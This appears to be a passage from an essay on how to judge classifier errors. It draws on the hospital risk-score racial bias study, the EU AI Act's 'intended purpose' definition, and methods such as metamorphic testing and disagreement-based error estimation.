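| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Next year's costs at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's costs in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Their diabetes and high blood pressure were also more severe. But the two groups had similar costs at each score, so the program predicted costs about equally well for both.

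Both results can hold because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A program that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including poor patients' difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

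The researchers used a simulation to measure the effect on the programme. They compared a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

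Obermeyer and colleagues did not train a new program for the simulation. In a separate experiment, they trained three in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
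| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The effect was smaller than that of swapping patients, probably in part because the swapping simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a program has to predict. The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health and cost, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84 per cent.

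### Accurate about cost and wrong about need

Here is an invented case with two places in the programme and four patients, whose costs the score predicts exactly.

| Patient | Predicted and actual cost | Chronic illnesses | Decision | Judged by cost | Judged by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $40,000 | 6 | Enrol | Right | Right |
| Ben | $34,000 | 3 | Enrol | Right | Wrong |
| Carl | $30,000 | 5 | Leave out | Right | Wrong |
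| Dina | $10,000 | 4 | Leave out | Right | Right |

The program makes no errors if the places should go to the patients who will cost the most, but the same outputs include two errors out of four if the places should go to the sickest patients.

The wolf classifier's training labels fitted both "wolf" and "snow", but this program's labels were sums of money, which rank Ben above Carl. Anyone who thinks that training sets the standard must therefore say that the program was right to leave Carl out, and can add that the hospital was wrong to use a cost forecast to find the sickest patients. This is a reasonable way to divide the blame, but it means that a program can select the wrong patients year after year without itself making any errors.

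Illness may also be the wrong standard, because the programme exists to help people and Ann may be so ill that extra appointments would do nothing for her. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals need to know how much each patient would benefit, but this is hard to estimate, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Need is then a stand-in for benefit, just as cost was a stand-in for need.

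### Whose task counts

The manufacturer had some reason to predict costs. Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, and an industry review of ten risk-scoring algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent medical crises, so even a hospital that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs. A doctor may instead want to find patients whose health is getting worse, whatever their care costs.

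Patients' wishes, by contrast, don't show what "high risk" should mean, because Ben and Carl may each simply want a place. Carl has a better complaint if the hospital told him it was choosing the sickest patients, since by that standard he should have come before Ben.

Leaving Carl out can be called right for the manufacturer's task and wrong for the doctor's, and anyone can check both judgements against the records. But they don't settle which ranking the hospital should use, and with only two places, it has to act on one. In Panama, the coin acceptor's new owner could replace the designer's purpose with his own, whereas a hospital may have several purposes at once and never have decided how to balance them.

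Suppose it ranks patients by an index in which *w* is the weight on cost:

$$\text{index} = w \times \frac{\text{cost}}{\$10{,}000} + (1-w) \times \text{number of illnesses}.$$

Ben scores 3.4*w* + 3(1 − *w*) and Carl scores 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*), so Carl ranks higher unless *w* is above about 0.83. If everyone at the hospital agrees that illness should have at least half the weight, enrolling Ben instead of Carl is an error, even though nobody has chosen an exact *w*. If a third place opens, the choice is between Ben and Dina, and Dina ranks higher only if *w* is below about 0.29. The agreement on illness allows values above and below 0.29, so neither choice is an error by the hospital's standard until somebody chooses a more precise weight.

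Conflicting purposes therefore leave some errors undetermined, but not all. This conclusion is less drastic than Buda and colleagues' rule that an output is fully correct only when everyone's requests agree. Under that rule, Carl's exclusion would not be fully correct if even one person objected to it, and neither would Ben's.

The people with the most relevant knowledge may have little influence. The hospital's doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, and 19.2 per cent of the patients in the programme were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

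### When a 20 per cent risk is enough

Even if everyone agrees on what "need" means, the right output depends on how the hospital will use it. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of needing the programme. Giving a place to someone who doesn't need it (a false alarm) counts as a loss of 1 unit, and missing someone who does counts as a loss of 9.

If *p* is the probability that a patient needs the programme, flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × 9. Flagging is cheaper when 1 − *p* is less than 9*p*, which means

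$$p > \frac{1}{1+9} = 0.1.$$

The hospital should therefore flag this patient, although she probably doesn't need the programme. If it flags 100 patients like her, about 80 will be false alarms, at a total cost of 80. If it flags none of them, it will miss about 20 who need the programme, at a total cost of 180. A classifier designed to make as few errors as possible would flag none of them, because that produces about 20 errors instead of about 80.

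Calling all 80 of those flags mistakes would be odd. A flag is false for 80 patients if it means "this patient needs the programme", but true for all 100 if it means "this patient's risk is high enough to justify a place". So the costs affect both what the category must mean for the output to be useful and how much the hospital should mind when the output is false.

People can also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. The hospital pays for unnecessary places, but the patient suffers from a miss. If the finance department thinks a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and the hospital should not flag a patient with a 20 per cent risk. An outsider who knew the agreed definition of need could use the records to check whether about 20 in every 100 such patients needed the programme, but not to determine where the threshold should be.

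The threshold also depends on what happens to the patients who score above it. Asking a doctor to look at a patient's file costs much less than a place in the programme, so it makes sense that the hospital asked doctors to consider many patients whom it did not identify automatically.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* describes a case with much more serious consequences. In 2015, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to take their English test. ETS classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests taken in the UK as "invalid", and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. An uncertain match was poor grounds for making someone leave the country, though it might have justified asking them to retake the test.

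### Serious and trivial mistakes

Ordinary training ignores such differences. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that a program gives the recorded label, so it doesn't matter whether the remaining probability goes to a similar category or an absurd one. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, object that this treats all mistakes alike, whatever their effect on the user or the task that uses the output. They asked 50 people how reasonable it would be to confuse each pair of ten categories, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and used the answers to weight the loss. Their network was almost as accurate as one trained normally (91.2 per cent compared with 91.9).

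Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, give the example of a household robot that mistakes another object for a plate and puts it in the dishwasher. The owner will probably forgive the robot if the object is a place mat, but a phone would be ruined. There are too many possible confusions for people to assign a penalty to each, so Abreu and colleagues use the similarity between categories instead, measured partly by their distance in WordNet.

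Similarity is convenient because a computer can calculate it without any information about the classifier's purpose, but it is an unreliable guide to harm. A poisonous mushroom is much more like an edible one than like an umbrella, yet a forager's app would be far safer calling it an umbrella than calling it edible. For a botanist counting species, confusing the two mushrooms might be a minor error.

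The task almost entirely determines how serious a mistake is, but it doesn't necessarily determine whether an output is a mistake. If a robot that only counts the objects on a table labels a phone "plate", the label does no damage but is still false. The consequences of an output help determine whether it is right only when the output is in effect a recommendation, as when the hospital flags a patient.

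### Systems that do not work at all

Each program discussed so far has been good at something. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* warns that people who debate the ethics of AI systems often assume, without checking, that the systems work. It draws on 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorts them by cause, from tasks that no program could perform to false claims by salespeople. In one example, New York's transport authority continued a trial of face recognition despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent. We can see that such a system has failed without settling a conflict between the designer's purposes and the operator's.

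Some of the impossible tasks are a problem for the view that an operator's intentions are enough to set a standard. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a program that they claimed could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. Critics replied that appearance has no plausible connection with crime except through bias in who gets called a criminal. If the operator uses "criminal" to mean someone with a criminal conviction, court records can show which outputs are wrong, even if the program is useless. But if the operator means someone who is criminal by nature and whose face shows it, there may be no fact for an output to get right, whatever the operator wants the program to detect.

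Predicting where crimes will happen is impossible for a different reason. The operator's intention is clear enough, and a prediction can be right or wrong because crimes do happen in particular places. But police records leave out many crimes and reflect where officers choose to patrol, so nobody has the data to train such a program properly or to count its errors.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

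Legislators have had to decide whose purposes count, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts with the provider's. The provider is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 changes kept both definitions.

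Under the Act, performance therefore depends on the provider's intentions, but only those it has put in writing or stated publicly, which a stranger could read without knowing what anyone privately wanted. If a company sold the hospital score in Europe, Carl's exclusion would count against the score's performance if the company's documents said it would find the patients with the greatest health needs, but not if they described it only as a forecast of next year's costs.

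Even if the provider of a high-risk system describes its product narrowly, Article 9 of the Act requires it to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term defined in Article 3(13). A provider could easily foresee that a hospital might use a cost forecast to choose patients.

Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, an organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls a deployer, becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a public hospital buys a budget-planning program and uses it to decide who is eligible for care. The hospital would probably take on the provider's duties, because Annex III treats assessing eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, as high-risk.

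These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the package to 27 July. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into other products from 2 August 2028.

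The program did not use race, but the researchers could find its bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) mentions bias in risk-scoring tools as a reason to let more providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. This change would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the hospital study.

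A provider's statements can conflict, and the definition in Article 3(12) lists several kinds of document without ranking them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* describes an American example of such a conflict. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition product Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a database of police mugshots. At the default setting, it falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with at least 95 or 99 per cent confidence. But its blog posts and other promotions had used 80 or 85 per cent, and the advice to raise the threshold was buried in manuals that users did not read. Under a definition like the EU's, lawyers could argue about whether the test used the product as Amazon intended, but the 28 matches would be false either way.

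## Finding errors without labels: consistency and disagreement tests

Researchers could find the hospital score's mistakes because the hospital had records of its patients' illnesses. Many operators have nothing comparable to check against. An office that installs an email filter doesn't know which of tomorrow's messages will be unwanted, and paying people to label them all would make the filter pointless. Engineers have therefore developed tests that find errors without labels. These tests would be the best practical evidence that errors don't depend on purposes if someone who didn't know anyone's purposes could also run them.

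### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, such as a list of right answers or a person who inspects every output. The difficulty of getting one is called the test oracle problem, and it is worst for programs written to find answers that people don't already know. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317 publications, used a formal specification as the oracle, but a learned classifier usually has no such specification.

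A tester can sometimes reject an output without knowing the right one. In an example from the software-testing site DevelopSense, a program gives 4.2 as the cosine of 72. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so 4.2 must be wrong. But the tester has to know that the program is supposed to compute cosines. If it is meant to compute how many metres a point on a large wheel is above the axle, 4.2 may be right.

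Recognizing a crash as an error seems to require less knowledge of what operators intend, since almost nobody wants a program to crash. But Barr and colleagues warn that this test is not universal, because some systems exist to find crashes. The test would also miss a classifier labeling a husky "wolf", because that error does not cause a crash.

### Comparing a program with itself

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking whether a program's outputs are consistent with each other instead of comparing each one with a known correct answer. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to tell whether the answer is right, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If the two lengths differ, at least one is wrong. They show this test exposing a fault in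 one such program on a small network.

The same method works for a classifier. A tester can mirror a photograph and see whether the label changes, without knowing what the photograph shows.

A program can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. *Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada, Varli et al., 2022) gives the example of a program that should compute |*x*| × (*x* + 2) × (*x* − 2) but, because of a misplaced bracket, computes |*x* × (*x* + 2) × (*x* − 2)|. For both 1 and −1, the right answer is −3 and the faulty program returns 3. A test that checks only whether *x* and −*x* give the same result will miss the error.

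The wolf classifier would probably pass the mirror test too, since flipping a photograph left to right leaves the snow at the bottom. A filter that delivers every message passes every test of this kind because its output never changes.

### How much error a disagreement proves

When outputs change, we can calculate the minimum error that the change implies. Let *h* be the classifier, *x* an input, *T(x)* its altered version and *c* the function that gives the right answers. Assume the alteration never changes the right answer, so *c(x)* = *c(T(x))*.

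1. If *h(x)* and *h(T(x))* differ, they can't both equal the one right answer, so at least one is wrong.
2. Let *d* be the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ, *e* the error rate on the originals and *e′* the error rate on the altered versions. By step 1, *d* ≤ *e* + *e′*.
3. Dividing by two gives the average error over both versions:

$$\frac{e+e'}{2} \geq \frac{d}{2}.$$

Suppose a tester mirrors 1,000 photographs and the label changes for 120 of them. At least 120 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong, so the error rate across both versions is at least 6 per cent. But all 120 errors could be on the mirrored versions, and the classifier might be perfect on the originals. The test also sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, because the classifier could have given the same wrong label to both versions of the other 880.

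The tester needs no labels for this calculation, only the assumption that mirroring is harmless.

### When mirroring changes the right answer

Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but mirroring a *b* turns it into a *d*. Suppose a program reads handwritten letters perfectly, and a tester gives it 100 letters along with their mirror images. Of these letters, 88 are *o*, *v*, *w* or *x*, which look much the same when mirrored, and 12 are *b* or *d*. The program correctly changes its answer for those 12. The tester, who assumes that mirroring never changes the correct answer, concludes that at least 12 of the program's 200 answers (6 per cent) are wrong, although all of them are correct.

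The bound can allow for this. If the alteration changes the right answer for a share *m* of the inputs, then at most *m* of the disagreements are innocent, so

$$\frac{e+e'}{2} \geq \frac{d-m}{2}.$$

For the letters, *d* and *m* are both 0.12, so the bound falls to zero. But finding *m* requires knowing when the right answer changes, which is part of what an answer key would have provided.

Driving systems show how much a tester may need to know. Mirroring a picture of a road that bends left makes the road bend right, so a steering program should change its output. A tester might require it to turn by the same amount in the opposite direction. In Britain, however, the mirrored picture shows the car on the wrong side of the road, and the correct response is to move back to the left.

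Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally requires knowledge of the problem. Swapping the start and the destination is a valid test only if every connection in the network works in both directions. In a town with one-way streets, the journey back can be longer, so a program that reports different lengths may be right both times.

Tramèr and colleagues' proof about distances between pictures suggests that nobody could list every harmless change to a picture without already being able to classify perfectly. But a tester needs only a few. A mirrored cat is still a cat, whatever anybody wants from the program, and knowing this is much easier than recognising every cat. Once someone has said that category 1 means "cat", a tester can find errors in photographs that nobody has labelled. If she knows only that the outputs are 0 and 1, she has no reason to treat mirroring as harmless.

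If she tried to learn the harmless changes from the program itself, she might learn its faults too. Some tools run a program many times and record patterns that hold in every run, including any that result from a fault. In the example with the misplaced bracket, such a tool would find that the output is never negative, and the wrong answers would pass a test based on that pattern. Barr and colleagues report that people who reviewed patterns that one tool had inferred from Java programs misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

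The training records are a better source for identifying harmless changes. Developers often add mirrored copies of photographs to the training set with their labels unchanged, and a stranger could discover this from the code. Someone who thinks that training determines what counts as an error can say that any change made this way is harmless. But if a careless engineer mirrored handwritten letters without changing their labels, a *b* that now looked like a *d* would still be labeled *b*, and her colleagues would call that a bug.

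Other methods learn what errors look like from examples. Ibrahimzada and colleagues describe a program that predicted with 93 per cent accuracy whether a piece of software would pass a test. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, trained a detector that scores how likely each of a classifier's outputs is to be right, and compared it with earlier detectors on 125 datasets. Neither method needs a label for the new case, but both depend on labels for the cases they learned from.

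### Two classifiers and one input

A tester can avoid the problem of harmless changes by running two classifiers on the same unaltered input. Software engineers did something similar decades ago when they hired separate teams to write the same program and compared the results.

If each input has one right answer, the same derivation applies, with *e* and *e′* as the two classifiers' error rates. For example, the email filter and the copy with the flipped bit disagree only about the two newsletters, so *d* is 0.2 and their average error rate must be at least 0.1.

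| Standard | Errors of the original filter | Errors of the altered filter | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's view of "unwanted" | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Employer's view of "unwanted" | 2 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Bulk mail | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |

The bound holds for all 1,024 ways of filling in the column of right answers, so someone who didn't know what either office wanted could still say that the two filters make at least two errors between them. This result is weak, though. It follows from the fact that two different lists of answers can't both match a third, and it doesn't show which filter is wrong.

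It also assumes that both filters are meant to detect the same thing. If one office uses its filter to stop unwanted mail and the other uses its filter to stop bulk mail, the filters can disagree about a newsletter and both be right. The assumption that each input has only one right answer can also fail. For an ImageNet photograph of a monitor on a desk, one network could output "monitor" and another "desk", and both labels would be correct.

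### From a lower limit to an estimate

Two networks that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to a share of 2ε, if they never err on the same input. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that in practice the disagreement is often close to ε, so one can estimate a network's error rate by training a second network and counting how often the two differ.

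They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and varied how the two networks differed. The table gives averages over 100 networks, with the lower limit *d*/2 for comparison.

| What differed between the networks | Measured error | Disagreement | Lower limit, *d*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs and starting coefficients | 33.6% | 34.8% | 17.4% |
| Training photographs only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 17.7% |
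| Starting coefficients only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 15.4% |
| Order of the photographs only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 15.1% |

Even when the two networks differed only in the order in which they saw the photographs, their disagreement rate was within 3.3 percentage points of their error rate. This is surprising because one would expect networks trained on the same photographs to share most of their mistakes, and so to disagree much less often than they err.

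Jiang and colleagues prove that error and disagreement are equal on average if the networks, as a group, are well calibrated. The group's confidence in a category is the share of networks that predict it. The group is well calibrated if, among all inputs for which its confidence in a category is *q*, that category is correct for a share *q*.

To see why this works, suppose that for each photograph in a set, 80 per cent of the networks answer "cat" and 20 per cent answer "dog", and that 80 per cent of the photographs show cats and the rest show dogs.

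- Two networks picked at random disagree when one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
- A network picked at random is wrong about a cat with probability 0.2 and about a dog with probability 0.8, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If only 30 per cent of the photographs show cats, the networks vote as before, so the disagreement is still 0.32, but the error rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. Kirsch and Gal (2022) use the same numbers in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* to show how far a classifier's predicted accuracy can be from its real accuracy.

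Critics of Jiang and colleagues' method object that it is circular. Checking that the networks are calibrated on new photographs requires labels for those photographs, and anyone who has the labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. They suggest that one can perhaps assume calibration when the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

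Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and it was worse overall on a dataset that also included shrunken ImageNet images. The assumption is therefore least reliable where an operator most needs a warning. But the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement seems to be a useful sign of error even though calibration doesn't fully explain why.

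More basically, the disagreement rate does not depend on what the categories mean. The two email filters disagree on a fifth of the messages, but their average error rate is 0.3 by the recipient's standard and 0.1 if category 1 means bulk mail, so no single number could be a good estimate of both. The estimate worked for CIFAR-10 because the networks were approximately calibrated to the labels that Jiang and colleagues used to measure error. A group of networks that had all learned to detect snow could agree almost perfectly in classifying huskies in snow as wolves, and an operator who wanted to find wolves would get an error estimate close to zero.

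### The same X-rays with two error rates

Operators most want an error estimate when they move a classifier to a new setting, such as when a hospital buys a program that another hospital trained. Jiang and colleagues tested whether disagreement could provide one, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly equaled error for most combinations of training and test images. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

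Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can work for every such move. Complete knowledge of the old hospital's inputs and labels, and of the new hospital's inputs, is not in general enough to determine the classifier's accuracy at the new hospital. That also requires an assumption strong enough to determine how the labels depend on the inputs there.

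An invented example shows why. A program calls a patient ill if an X-ray has a shadow. At the old hospital, half the patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90 per cent of the ill and 30 per cent of the healthy. The program is wrong about 20 per cent of patients. At the new hospital, 360 of 1,000 X-rays have a shadow, and nobody has diagnosed the patients. Two explanations fit:

- **A shadow means what it did before.** At the old hospital, 75 per cent of patients with a shadow were ill, as were 12.5 per cent of those without one. If this still holds, 90 of the 360 patients with a shadow are healthy and 80 of the other 640 are ill. The program makes 170 errors, or 17 per cent.
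- **The illness is rarer but looks the same.** If only 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, 90 of them have a shadow, and so do 270 of the 900 healthy patients, which again makes 360. The program misses 10 ill patients and raises 270 false alarms. It makes 280 errors, or 28 per cent.

The X-rays and the program's outputs are identical in both cases, so a method that correctly estimates 17 per cent under the first explanation will be wrong under the second. If there is no limit on how the link between shadows and illness could change, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

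Garg and colleagues also show that finding the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. If a method could report the accuracy of any program on 1,000 unlabelled photographs, someone could change a program's answer for one photograph, see whether the reported accuracy rose or fell, and repeat this for every photograph. With two categories, this would reveal all the correct labels. A method that needs no assumptions would therefore already have to contain enough information to label every photograph correctly.

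Estimates can still be useful despite the proof. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled photographs wrong, they find the confidence level that exactly 100 of its outputs fall below. If its outputs for 180 of 1,000 new, unlabelled photographs fall below that level, they estimate an error rate of 18 per cent. In their experiments, mostly on image collections, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They accept that it must fail for some kinds of change in the data, and an operator can't tell from the unlabelled photographs alone whether they are facing one of those changes.

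This limit is separate from the question of what an output means. At the new hospital, everyone agrees on what "ill" means, and each patient is either ill or not, but nobody yet knows which patients are ill. A doctor could find out by examining them. A stranger who didn't know whether the program was supposed to detect illness or shadows couldn't learn that from the examinations.

### "Cat" more probable than "animal"

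Every test so far has needed some assumption about the inputs, but a test for contradictions might seem to need none. Suppose a program gives a photograph a 0.8 probability of showing a cat and a 0.6 probability of showing an animal. Every cat is an animal, so these numbers can't both be right, whatever the photograph shows.

One can even improve them without looking at it. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Replacing both numbers with 0.7 lowers the total in every possible case:

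| What the photograph shows | Score for 0.8 and 0.6 | Score for 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Another animal | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| No animal | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the program gives yes-or-no answers, the earlier bound applies. Whenever it answers yes to "cat" and no to "animal", at least one answer is false. If it does this for 12 per cent of photographs, its average error rate over the two questions is at least 6 per cent.

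The strongest case for finding errors without labels is a classifier that gives a photograph 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal". The tester needs to know only that every cat is an animal and that each number is the probability that the photograph shows that thing. But many image classifiers give each photograph a single label, and their probabilities add up to 1 across all the categories. For such a classifier, the same numbers can be an excellent forecast of the label, since most people would call a photograph of a cat "cat". A language model that continues "the pet asleep on the sofa is a" should also give "cat" a higher probability than "animal", because writers use "cat" more often there. These probabilities are consistent because they measure which word is likely to come next, not what the pet is.

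Someone must therefore read a program's outputs as claims before logic can show that it has made an error. This may not require knowing much about the operator. If the outputs are English sentences, anyone who speaks English can see that "this is a cat" and "this is not an animal" can't both be true of the same thing, whatever the operator wants.

If the outputs are only numbered, a stranger might notice in the label file that every photograph in category 1 is also in category 2, and suspect that the categories are "cat" and "animal". But the same pattern would have appeared if the wolf experimenters had recorded both the animal and the background, because every photograph labelled "wolf" would also have been labelled "snow". A program that answered "wolf" and "no snow" for a wolf on a beach would break the pattern, even though both answers would be right.
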